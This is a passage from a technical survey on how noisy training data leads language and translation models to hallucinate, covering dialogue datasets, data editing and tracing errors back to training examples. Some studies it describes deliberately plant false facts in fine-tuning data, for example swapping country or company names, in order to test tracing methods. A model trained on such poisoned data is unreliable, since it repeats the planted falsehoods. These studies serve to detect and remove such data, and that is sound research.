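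The rise from 41 to 120 suggests that distillation multiplies hallucinations even without added noise, but the count is rough because some pairs always rank in the lowest 1%, however good the translations are, and two similar German sentences can correctly have the same English translation. The 120 cases make up less than 0.1% of the data.

The back-translation test used a million English sentences from WMT. The program flagged 7,280 pairs from the network trained on repeated references and 5,009 from the one trained on random one-off pairs, but only 3 and 12 from the two networks whose noise used repeated sources. The test included no network without added noise for comparison. The 7,280 is probably an underestimate, since the program could flag at most 10,000 pairs and this network gave over 176,000 English sentences a translation it also used for another sentence. Random one-off pairs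 had made no difference when the network translated talks but badly damaged its translations of WMT text, as one would expect if the network had learned to distinguish talks from WMT text.

Raunak and colleagues didn't train any students on these data. Dankers and Raunak (2025) did so in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in five language directions. They compared each student with a network of the same size trained on the original references. Looping and detached outputs are both rare, but the students produced more of each. Looping outputs were 31.0% more common on average, although the increase varied widely and there was none for Polish to English. Detached outputs, which the study counted as translations that recurred at least five times, were 13.8% more common.

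But distillation also removed noise. The students translated better overall than the networks trained on the original references, and for pairs with poor references they translated better than their teachers. Learning from another network's output can therefore correct many bad references and still make extreme failures more common. The students' looping fell by 59% when the teacher had been briefly fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs that it already translated well and with confidence. Fine-tuning on random pairs did not reduce looping.

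### Synthetic text for large language models

Large language models now write much of the training data for other models, and they can produce the same noise patterns without anyone intending it. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, while translating text for a training set, sometimes ignored the source and wrote a sentence like "You have been trained on data up until October 2023". This happened about 9,000 times in Georgian and 4,000 times in Ukrainian. Many sources therefore shared one reference, the pattern that had led Raunak and colleagues' network to copy training sentences. The developers deleted every line in those languages that contained "2023".

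Several recent experiments repeatedly retrain a model on its own output. The closest to a test of faithfulness is *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026). Bhandari and Lingthep fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions from research abstracts, then trained each new generation on the previous generation's answers. They measured what share of the disease and chemical names in the answers also appeared in the abstract. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this share fell by 24 percentage points after three rounds, whereas it rose by 9 points with repeated training on the human answers. The model's answers also grew from 42 to 60 words. Bhandari and Lingthep don't call the result a hallucination rate, because a name missing from the abstract may just be a different term for something in it.

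In other cases, retraining mainly produces omissions. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays, then retrained it on its own reports for four generations. The share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. The 20% figure is doubtful, because they also report that the model came to describe a collapsed lung in 95% of images.

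Retraining on generated text can also make a model less accurate on factual questions. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, retrained Gemma 3 1B on mixtures of real and generated text. Its factual accuracy fell while its answers remained well formed, and the decline began sooner when more of the text was generated. When half the text was generated, the model answered one question about Indian religious history correctly in early generations of retraining, but by the eleventh it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98.

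These experiments are harsher than normal practice, since most of them replace human data and don't filter the output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) found that small models trained only on their own text kept losing rare words, but the losses levelled off when as little as 10% of each generation's data was fresh human text. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) also reports that a modest share of real data prevented degeneration. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, tested continued pretraining, which is a more realistic setting. Accuracy dropped consistently when the synthetic share was high, and selecting better synthetic text only partly prevented the drop.

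Distillation can also reduce hallucination if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from the text the teacher generates. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), this made summaries more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning did in most of the cases tested.

### Memorised examples

Noise is not the only explanation for hallucinated translations, and Raunak and colleagues tested another one themselves. They suspected that a network hallucinates more readily on sentences that it has learned by heart. To find such sentences, they trained ten networks on different random samples of the talks, with no noise added, and calculated for each pair $i$

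$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = E[M_i \mid i \in S] - E[M_i \mid i \notin S]$$

where $S$ is the training sample and $M_i$ measures how closely a network's translation of sentence $i$ matches the reference. The value is high if networks translate the sentence well only when they have trained on it.

They then put each of 30 common words, one at a time, in front of a sentence and checked whether the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. At least one of the words caused a hallucination for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but for only 1 of 100 sentences chosen at random from the rest. The gap shrinks to 8 against 4 if a translation must be identical to the reference to count as a match.

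Many of the memorised pairs that the paper prints are correct but odd, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" with "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Accurate but rare examples can therefore also leave a network prone to hallucination, at least when its input changes slightly. Some memorised pairs could still be noisy, since a wrong translation follows no rule and can only be memorised. Raunak and colleagues didn't check how many were. The original data did contain noise, such as a less memorised pair that matches a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with "it looks like the technological problem is solved".

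Distillation seems to strengthen memorisation too. Dankers and Raunak took the training references that a network reproduced exactly and measured the share it could still produce from at most three quarters of the source. That share was 57% higher for student networks than for networks trained on the original references. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", translated it and added the web address that followed it in the full training sentence.

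### Exposure bias and unfamiliar subjects

Exposure bias is another possible cause. During training, a network only continues text written by humans, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested German–English networks trained on medical text. Human judges found hallucinations in 1–2% of the translations of new medical sentences, but in 33–35% of the translations of computing, legal and religious texts and film subtitles. One network translated a line of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets.

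To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the network gave to the correct translation and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, it gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable per word. Once a translation begins with "Do not", a familiar medical warning can therefore be almost as probable as the correct continuation. Keeping more partial translations at each step makes hallucination more common, because a bad opening is more likely to survive. The hallucination rate was 27% when the network kept one and 39% when it kept the best 50.

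They then continued the training with a different objective, Minimum Risk Training, which has the network write several translations of its own and minimises their expected error:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error of a translation $\tilde y$ compared with the reference $y$. Because the network now learns from its own output, exposure bias should largely disappear. The hallucination rate on unfamiliar subjects fell from 33–35% to 26–29%. That is a reduction of at most about a fifth, and some of it may come from scoring whole sentences instead of single words.

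The change of subject had a much larger effect. The same network, trained on the same noisy data, hallucinated on about 1 in 100 medical sentences and 1 in 3 sentences on other subjects. Noise in the medical data can't explain that difference by itself, although it may have influenced what the network wrote when it hallucinated.

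## Wizard of Wikipedia: rewriting ungrounded dialogue replies

Noisy training examples are harder to identify in dialogue than in translation, because a good reply, unlike a good translation, can add information that is not in its source. They are also harder to remove, because deleting a bad reply leaves a gap in the conversation. Researchers have tried rewriting the bad replies instead.

### Why the replies strayed from the text

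In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system has to write the next reply in a conversation using a short text on the conversation's subject. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) had pairs of crowd workers chat about 1,365 topics. One worker played a curious apprentice. The other, the wizard, saw passages from Wikipedia before each turn, picked the most relevant sentence (or none) and wrote a reply. Systems trained on the 22,311 conversations learn to write the wizard's replies, with the chosen sentence as the source.

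The wizards had little reason to keep to that sentence. Their instructions were not to parrot it, and to make the facts fun and engaging if possible. In one conversation, an apprentice asks whether the wizard surfs. The chosen sentence explains that a surfer rides the face of a moving wave. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", and adds that riding the forward face of a wave is exhilarating. The chosen sentence supports the part about the wave but not the wizard's claim to love surfing.

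Ungrounded replies are common in Wizard of Wikipedia. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of the training replies used the first person. Using an automatic checker, they estimated that only 23% followed from the chosen Wikipedia sentence.

### Auditing the replies

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists sort 200 randomly chosen training replies into five categories:

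- Entailment: the source supports everything in the reply, and the reply fits the conversation.
- Uncooperative: the source supports everything, but the reply ignores or misleads the other person. In one case, an apprentice who couldn't find a job asked what the wizard did for a living, and got a definition of marketing.
- Hallucination: the source doesn't support the reply's content.
- Partial hallucination: the source supports only part of the reply, as with the surfing wizard.
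- Generic: the reply has no real content, such as "Sounds good".

The linguists labelled 19.7% of the replies as hallucination and 42.3% as partial hallucination, 62.0% in total, with close agreement (kappa of 0.89). Four crowd workers then labelled 4,000 more replies and put the total at 74.4%. The linguists' sample of 200 replies has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The crowd workers probably applied the categories more strictly.

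The linguists found similar totals in CMU-DoG, a dataset of conversations about films (66.5%), and in Topical-Chat (63.9%). Most of the hallucinated replies in these datasets had no support at all. The sources are also much longer, at 215 and 300 words compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia, which may have made workers less inclined to use them.

### Ordinary conversation or error?

Opinions, feelings and personal experience made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Much of the rest consisted of unsupported factual claims, some true and some false.

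Most of these replies are ordinary conversation when a person writes them. Someone who surfs can say so, and the instructions encouraged such remarks. The 62% therefore measures how often the replies go beyond one sentence of Wikipedia, and is not an error rate.

After training on these conversations, GPT-2 answered a question about cinematography by claiming to be studying it and to have practised photography for over 15 years. Such a claim may have been true of a crowd worker, but it is false when a program imitates it, just as the editors' correct weekdays became wrong in the headline example. Opinions are less clearly a problem. Calling science fiction an amazing genre misleads nobody, and a developer who wanted a chatty companion might keep such replies. Rashkin and colleagues exclude them because they want a system that only passes on information a user can check.

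### Do models amplify the noise?

Dziri and colleagues trained three systems on each dataset and had the same linguists label 200 replies from each. The systems were GPT-2, a general pretrained network; DoHA, which is based on BART and processes the source separately from the conversation; and CTRL, which is GPT-2 with control tokens like Filippova's noise tags. The table shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia (the remaining replies were generic).

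| Replies by | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2's replies contained hallucinations 19 percentage points more often than the replies in its training data. They also kept much less of the source, and wholly hallucinated replies were more than three times as common. DoHA's increase of 6.5 points could be due to chance in samples of this size. On the other two datasets, GPT-2 and DoHA again hallucinated more often than the human-written replies, by 6 to 15 points, while CTRL roughly matched the human rate.

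The crowd workers' replies came from the training set and the models' replies from the test set, so the comparison isn't exact. About half of the test set covers topics absent from training, which could have made the models look worse. This probably doesn't explain GPT-2's result, because Rashkin and colleagues found their own GPT-2 about equally faithful on familiar and unfamiliar topics.

Their results cast some doubt on amplification. According to their automatic checker, the source implied 34% of GPT-2's replies but only 23% of the training replies, so the network was more faithful than its data. The linguists' labels, which show the opposite, deserve more trust than the checker, but the disagreement is odd.

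Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes of amplification, including exposure bias, log loss, patterns learned in pretraining, and decoding, but didn't test any of them. Their decoding method, top-p sampling with p = 0.6, can make a majority pattern even more common in the output, as explained in the section on Gigaword.

### What CTRL's low rate cost

Rashkin and colleagues designed CTRL to learn from noisy replies without copying their faults. Tokens label each training reply by three features: whether it uses the first person, whether the share of its words found in the source is high, medium or low, and whether the source appears to imply it. When the system generates a reply, it always receives the tokens for no first person, high overlap and implied by the source.

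In their tests with T5, human raters scored faithfulness at 4.64 out of 5 with the control tokens and 3.66 without. Relevance to the conversation fell only from 4.84 to 4.66 when the tokens were used. The linguists in the audit found a much bigger drawback in the GPT-2 version, which Dziri and colleagues had to rebuild because the original code wasn't public. In that version, 42.0% of the replies were faithful but uncooperative. Most of these copied long stretches of Wikipedia, a predictable result of using tokens for high word overlap. When told that someone had too little balance even to ride a bike, a GPT-2 model with control tokens replied that people also use unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking.

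CTRL therefore hallucinated less than the crowd workers, but a smaller share of its replies were both faithful and cooperative (19.5% against 24.1%). Ranking the table by hallucination rate alone would put CTRL first.

### How FaithDial edited the replies

Training only on the faithful replies would have meant discarding most of the data. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, kept the conversations and paid crowd workers to correct them. The workers followed these rules:

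1. Replace unsupported content with content from the source, in new words.
2. If the source doesn't answer the question, admit not knowing and offer something relevant from the source.
3. Add supported content to generic replies, and make uncooperative ones fit the conversation.
4. If the apprentice's next message no longer makes sense, edit that too.

The edited replies also present the wizard as a bot. The one about surfing begins, "Unfortunately, it's impossible for me to surf. Remember, I'm just your virtual bot!" It then explains how surfers ride waves.

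The dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 conversations with 50,761 messages. Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the apprentice's messages. The budget covered only 44% of the eligible training conversations, but all of the eligible validation and test conversations. Workers earned about $17–18 an hour.

Ten workers edited the replies after passing a 20-question test and a trial round. A linguistics student checked samples of their work every day, and software blocked copying from the source. Three new workers then judged 500 edited replies. By majority vote, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% before editing.

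### Training on the edited replies

Dziri and colleagues trained the same networks separately on the original and the edited data. Human raters judged 200 replies that each version of T5 gave in the FaithDial test conversations, and scored the faithful ones for cooperativeness from 1 to 4.

| Training method | Hallucinated, original data | Hallucinated, edited data | Cooperativeness, original data | Cooperativeness, edited data |
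| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 23.2% | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Control tokens | 44.2% | 20.8% | 1.97 | 2.55 |
| Loss truncation | 42.5% | 24.2% | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Contrastive objective | not tested | 19.9% | not tested | 3.79 |

Ordinary training on the edited data cut hallucination by 32.6 points, while applying control tokens or loss truncation to the original data cut it by 12 to 13 points. Editing also made the faithful replies more cooperative, whereas control tokens made them less so. The edited data was about a third the size of the original training data.

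The contrastive objective is a separate change to training. It represents the conversation and source as a vector $c$, the faithful reply as $x^+$, and up to eight unfaithful replies as further vectors. It then adds the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

where $x'$ runs over all the replies. This loss falls as the faithful reply's vector becomes more similar to $c$ and those of the unfaithful replies become less similar. Some of the unfaithful replies are the wizards' original ones. Others come from a network trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, which received sources with altered names or verbs. The objective lowered hallucination by a further 3.3 points, or about seven replies in 200. Roughly nine tenths of the total improvement therefore came from the data.

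An automatic classifier showed a much larger effect, with T5's hallucination rate falling from 46.5% to 4.3%. But Dziri and colleagues had trained that classifier to distinguish original hallucinated replies from faithful ones, most of which had been edited. It may therefore be partly detecting the editors' style, such as remarks about being a bot. That would explain why it flagged so few of the replies that human raters rejected. On a separate measure based on question answering, T5's score rose only from 75.2 to 79.5.

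The human ratings are good evidence that the replies in the training data caused much of the hallucination, but they don't show how much of the improvement is in factual claims. Raters counted invented personal experience as hallucination, so a network could improve a great deal just by no longer producing it.

These results also suggest that cleaning is not enough. After training on edited data in which 5.6% of the replies were hallucinated, T5 hallucinated in 23.2% of its own replies, about four times the rate in the data and a gap similar to the one in ToTTo. But models do not always hallucinate more than their training data. The FaithDial workers labelled 71.4% of the original replies as hallucinated, while T5 trained on those replies hallucinated in only 55.8%.

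### Transfer to other conversations

The edited data also helped on unedited conversations. Human raters compared T5 trained on FaithDial with T5 trained on each test dataset's own conversations.

| Test conversations | Hallucinated, trained on own data | Hallucinated, trained on FaithDial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Topical-Chat | 71.4% | 41.0% |

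The gain on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat is harder to attribute to a closer match between training and test data, since FaithDial was the less similar training set for both. Cooperativeness fell from 3.43 to 3.29 on CMU-DoG and from 3.53 to 3.07 on Topical-Chat, where the replies also became less engaging.

Raters also judged answers to 200 questions that the source couldn't answer. The network trained on edited data with the contrastive objective handled 83.2% of them appropriately, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the original data with loss truncation. The two networks differed in both data and training method, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

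### Using the bad replies

Editing leaves behind a large set of labelled bad replies, which can also be useful. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, used labels from FaithDial to train a copy of a dialogue network on hallucinated replies. They then moved the original network's parameters in the opposite direction. In the simplest form of this idea,

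$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters, $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ those of the copy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Their own version gives each parameter a different weight, according to how much it affects the network's predictions. It made replies more faithful at a small cost on other measures. But discouraging hallucination alone also led to more copying from the source, as it had with CTRL, so they added a third network trained on replies that rephrased their sources.

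### Large models: dropping, re-sourcing and rewriting

Ungrounded replies still affect larger models. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) studied ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions from retrieved climate documents. Its sources supported only 30% of the claims in its answers, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, which has the same base model. In part of the fine-tuning data, non-experts had answered open-ended questions, and the sources supported 43% of the claims in those answers. These annotators had supplied only web addresses, and a program had picked a passage from each page.

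Thulke and colleagues removed the roughly 3,300 non-expert examples that came with such passages, about 4% of the fine-tuning data. The share of claims that GPT-4o judged to be supported rose from 30% to 57%, and from 44% to 58% on a second set of questions about climate policy. That is a large effect for removing so little data, though 43% of the claims in the first set were still unsupported. They suggest keeping such answers and finding a passage that supports each claim, but they haven't tested this. It would correct the source instead of the reply, as the cleaning of E2E did.

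Models can also do the rewriting, which is much cheaper than hiring editors (the section on patient summaries covers a small set cleaned by hand). Some of this rewriting has goals other than grounding. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1 to make customer-service replies clearer and more natural while keeping them consistent with the original answers, which would tend to preserve any ungrounded content in those answers.

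In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) started with 3,468 prompts and crowd-written replies from a general assistant dataset. For prompts that call for factual knowledge, their Evidence Rewrite method has the base model draft a reply, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and has GPT-4o-mini write a new reply from the supported claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the results and asked it about 500 people, places and other subjects. Web searches supported 80.1% of its claims, compared with 76.6% after training on the original replies and 73.0% after training on the base model's unchecked drafts, so the gain seems to come from the checking.

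A stricter method, Recall Rewrite, keeps the human reply but removes claims that the base model can't consistently recall. The share of supported claims rose to 84.2%. The model also refused to answer about 55 of the 500 subjects, up from 2, and made 6,157 supported claims instead of 8,059. When asked for biographies of 500 people, it refused 252 times. Both methods address factual accuracy without a given source, so they are only indirect evidence about grounding. (The section on unfamiliar facts covers what a model already knows.) Recall Rewrite also takes a lot of computation, since every factual claim needs five questions and ten sampled answers, and Becker and colleagues recommend it more as a diagnostic tool than as a way to prepare large datasets.

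Rewriting text can also make it less useful for training. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that training image-description models on pairs of good and bad descriptions worked less well when GPT had rewritten the pairs than when the model had generated them itself, because rewriting made the good and bad descriptions less distinct. This may not be a problem for a model that simply imitates corrected replies, since it doesn't learn from that contrast.

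## New York Times summaries: tracing errors back to training examples

In error tracing, researchers collect a few bad summaries from a trained network, find the training examples responsible for them, remove those examples and retrain. The cleaning methods in the earlier sections began by deciding what counted as an error in the training data, but error tracing needs no hand-written description of the noise. If the errors go away after retraining, the removed examples probably caused them.

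Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tried tracing errors back to training examples on a dataset of New York Times articles, whose reference summaries often name the journalist. One begins "Jon Pareles reviews performance by Devo", but his name is in the byline, not the text of the review. As with the weekdays, a network that learns to open with a journalist's name can't get the right one from the text. BART's summary of a review of the play *Snakebit* credited Ben Brantley, while the reference credits Peter Marks.

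### Influence functions and TracIn

The exact way to find the responsible examples would be to remove each one in turn, retrain, and see whether the bad output becomes less likely. A dataset of 200,000 examples would need 200,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to neural networks, estimate the result from a single trained network:

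$$S_{\text{inf}}(z, z') = \nabla \ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

Here $z$ is the output to explain, $z'$ is a training example and $\ell$ is the log loss. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, a training step that improves the network's prediction of $z'$ also makes $z$ more likely. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that raise the average loss only slightly.

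Koh and Liang found that these estimates closely matched the effect of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of large networks. The Hessian is also too large to work with easily, with $10^{16}$ entries for a network with 100 million parameters.

TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian. Each time the network trains on $z'$, its loss on $z$ goes up or down a little, and TracIn estimates the sum of these changes from a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

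$$S_{\text{trac}}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell(z';\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to a tenth of the pictures in an image dataset and ranked every picture by its influence on itself. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions.

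Errors are easier to trace in a classifier with ten labels, because training examples that make the wrong label more likely usually make the right one less likely. This isn't true of text, where a wrong sentence can be almost identical to the correct one. Suppose a network writes that China have reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup, when the article says England. Many football reports in the training data make this sentence more likely, but they do the same for the correct sentence, so removing them won't fix the error. Another weakness is that the product of gradients is accurate only for very small changes in the parameters.

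Ladhak and colleagues tested TracIn but not the full influence functions, which required too much computation for their networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested influence functions on large language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they did poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a change in parameters need not change the model's behaviour.

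### Adding the corrected output

Contrastive Error Attribution, the method that Ladhak and colleagues propose, compares each bad output $\hat y$ with a corrected version $y$ that differs from it as little as possible. It looks for training examples that favour the bad version over the corrected one:

$$S^c = S\big((x,\hat y), z'\big) - S\big((x,y), z'\big)$$

An ordinary football report supports both versions about equally, so its score is close to zero. A reference that wrongly includes "China" supports only the bad version.

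To test the method on errors with a known origin, they planted some in XSum. They took the pairs that had "England" in both the article and the reference, and changed it to "China" in the reference with a probability of one half. This produced 2,383 false references, 1.17% of the training data. After fine-tuning on the altered data, BART made the same mistake in some of its own summaries. The tracing then went as follows:

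1. Take five summaries in which BART wrote "China" for "England", and correct that word in each.
2. Start from an early checkpoint and take three small training steps towards the corrected summaries. Go back to the same checkpoint and take three steps towards the wrong ones. The result is two slightly different networks, with parameters $\theta^{y}$ and $\theta^{\hat y}$.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both networks and subtract:

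$$S^c_{\text{grad}}(x',y') = \ell(x',y';\theta^{y}) - \ell(x',y';\theta^{\hat y})$$

4. Train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and rank the whole dataset with it. Individual scores are noisy, and the classifier can learn what the bad examples have in common.

To use invented numbers, a reference with a planted "China" might have a loss of 31 under the corrected network and 29 under the other, for a score of 2. A reference that correctly says "England" might have losses of 24 and 25, for a score of −1. A report on a court case might have a loss of 27 under both, for a score of zero. The method therefore selects examples that become harder to predict when the network's mistake is corrected. It also requires less computation than TracIn, which needs a separate gradient for every training example.

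### How well it found the planted errors

Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with three other pairs of places. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if all the planted errors come first. A random ranking scores roughly the percentage of examples that contain a planted error.

| Planted change | Share of data | Keyword retrieval | TracIn | Contrastive Error Attribution |
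| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England to China | 1.17% | 31.7 | 5.7 | 94.1 |
| Wales to Scotland | 0.92% | 7.7 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Australia to France | 0.35% | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| London to Belfast | 0.61% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.4 |
| Mean | | 12.9 | 3.2 | 93.2 |

The keyword method, BM25, ranks training examples by the words they share with the bad output and uses no information from the network. It still did better than TracIn on every change. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) had similarly reported that BM25 did better than gradient-based methods on factual statements.

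Most of the improvement comes from the contrast. On the London–Belfast change, the gradient steps alone scored 17.7. Adding the contrast raised this to 86.5, and adding the classifier raised it to 96.4. TracIn went from 2.1 to 86.8 when Ladhak and colleagues added the contrast and the classifier, so its gradients contained the information needed to find the errors.

The planted errors are easy for this method to find, though. All 2,383 are the same substitution, and the correction in step 1 is its exact reverse. Natural noise is more varied. On the New York Times data, the method's average precision was 44.7, compared with 17.8 for a random ranking and 21.0 for TracIn. The planted test also measured only whether the method found the errors, not whether removing them stopped BART from writing "China".

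### Retraining on New York Times data

Ladhak and colleagues collected 20 New York Times summaries in which BART had named a person the article didn't mention, and deleted the name from each. For example, "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples" became "Travel article on Naples". They then traced the errors to training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned BART again.

A program that recognises names checked the new summaries. It counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a person's name and no part of that name was in the article. For comparison, the program also served as a rule-based filter, removing every training pair whose reference failed this check.

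| Examples chosen by | Examples removed | Summaries with invented people | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | 0 | 18.05% | 44.5 |
| Rule-based filter | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.9 |
| Keyword retrieval | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.2 |
| Keyword retrieval | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.7 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.2 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.2 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.8 |
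| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.5 |

Removing 50,000 traced examples cut the rate by 71%, more than the filter did. Some of these names aren't really invented. For example, BART correctly credited George Vecsey for a column about the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., but the check counts that as a hallucination because the column doesn't contain Vecsey's name.

Before cleaning, about 17.8% of the training references named a person missing from the article, and 18.05% of BART's summaries did too. The closeness of these rates fits the account of log loss in the section on Gigaword.

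### How much this proves

These results are good evidence that noise causes hallucination. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes errors come from noise, and that it may not help if a network has learned misleading patterns from clean data. The method will rank the training examples whether or not any of them caused the errors. But retraining tests the assumption, since the errors shouldn't disappear if the removed examples didn't cause them.

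BART may instead have changed because it had less data. If 23,000 bad references are 17.8% of the total, the training set had about 130,000 pairs, and removing 50,000 took away more than a third. Ladhak and colleagues don't report a run with 50,000 examples removed at random, in the main results or the appendices. The nearest substitute is TracIn, whose ranking was only slightly better than random. Removing the 50,000 examples it selected left the rate almost unchanged. Keyword retrieval ranked the examples about as badly as TracIn, but removing its choices cut the rate by 18%. Removing examples at random might therefore reduce the rate somewhat, but probably by nowhere near 71%.

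Removing the 50,000 examples lowered ROUGE-L by two points, probably because many of them were good examples. Only about 23,000 references failed the name check, so at least 27,000 of the removed examples had passed it. As on XSum, leaving out unsupported names can lower the score by itself, but this is a less likely explanation because the rule-based filter also removed most of the invented names and its score rose slightly.

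Some of those 27,000 were still noisy. The program didn't recognise Jon Pareles or the restaurant critic Joanne Starkey as people, so the filter left their bylines in the training data, and BART could still learn from them to name a reviewer. This may be why the filter left 7.14%, and how the tracing method did better without any rules. For *Snakebit*, the network trained on filtered data credited another critic, Stephen Holden, while the one trained after tracing wrote only that it was a review of the play.

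The remaining 5.24% could come from noise that the method missed, from BART's pretraining, or from causes unrelated to noise. Ladhak and colleagues didn't sort the remaining errors by cause, so the figure is weak evidence against the claim that cleaning the training data is enough. The 71% reduction also applies only to unsupported names of people, because the experiment didn't measure invented dates, places or events.

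They ran the same procedure on E2E, starting from five flawed restaurant descriptions. The share of semantic errors fell from 6.08% to 2.76%, compared with 5.08% for TracIn and 1.43% for Dušek and colleagues' handwritten rules. Every method removed the same number of examples, about half of the dataset, and BLEU still rose from 33.8 to 35.2. Tracing took far less human work than writing the rules. But most errors in E2E are omissions, so the result is only weak evidence about hallucination.

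### Tracing in larger models

Finding and removing the causes of an error also works in larger models if the errors come from fine-tuning. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in fine-tuning data by swapping names, for example replacing Microsoft with Google. For Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares gradients ranked 63% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, did equally well. Removing the traced examples and retraining changed the model's false answers, confirming that the tracing had found their source. Two of the more elaborate influence methods couldn't run on a model of this size.

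BM25 did better than TracIn in Ladhak and colleagues' test but worse than gradient methods here. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues that such conflicts are hard to explain because the tests differ in data, questions and task at once.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports a related success in reducing harmful behaviour rather than false statements. Removing the most influential fine-tuning examples and retraining Qwen2.5-7B substantially reduced a trait the paper labels "evil".

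Pretraining data is harder to trace because there is so much of it. The simplest approach is to search it for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It is fast because it looks for exact matches, but *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it often failed to find the source of longer code passages when someone had renamed the variables.

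Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched pretraining text for the errors of models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The results depended on the subject:

- When models imported software packages that don't exist, between 38% and 72% of the made-up names occurred in the text. Many had been correct in their original setting, for example as a file in somebody's own project.
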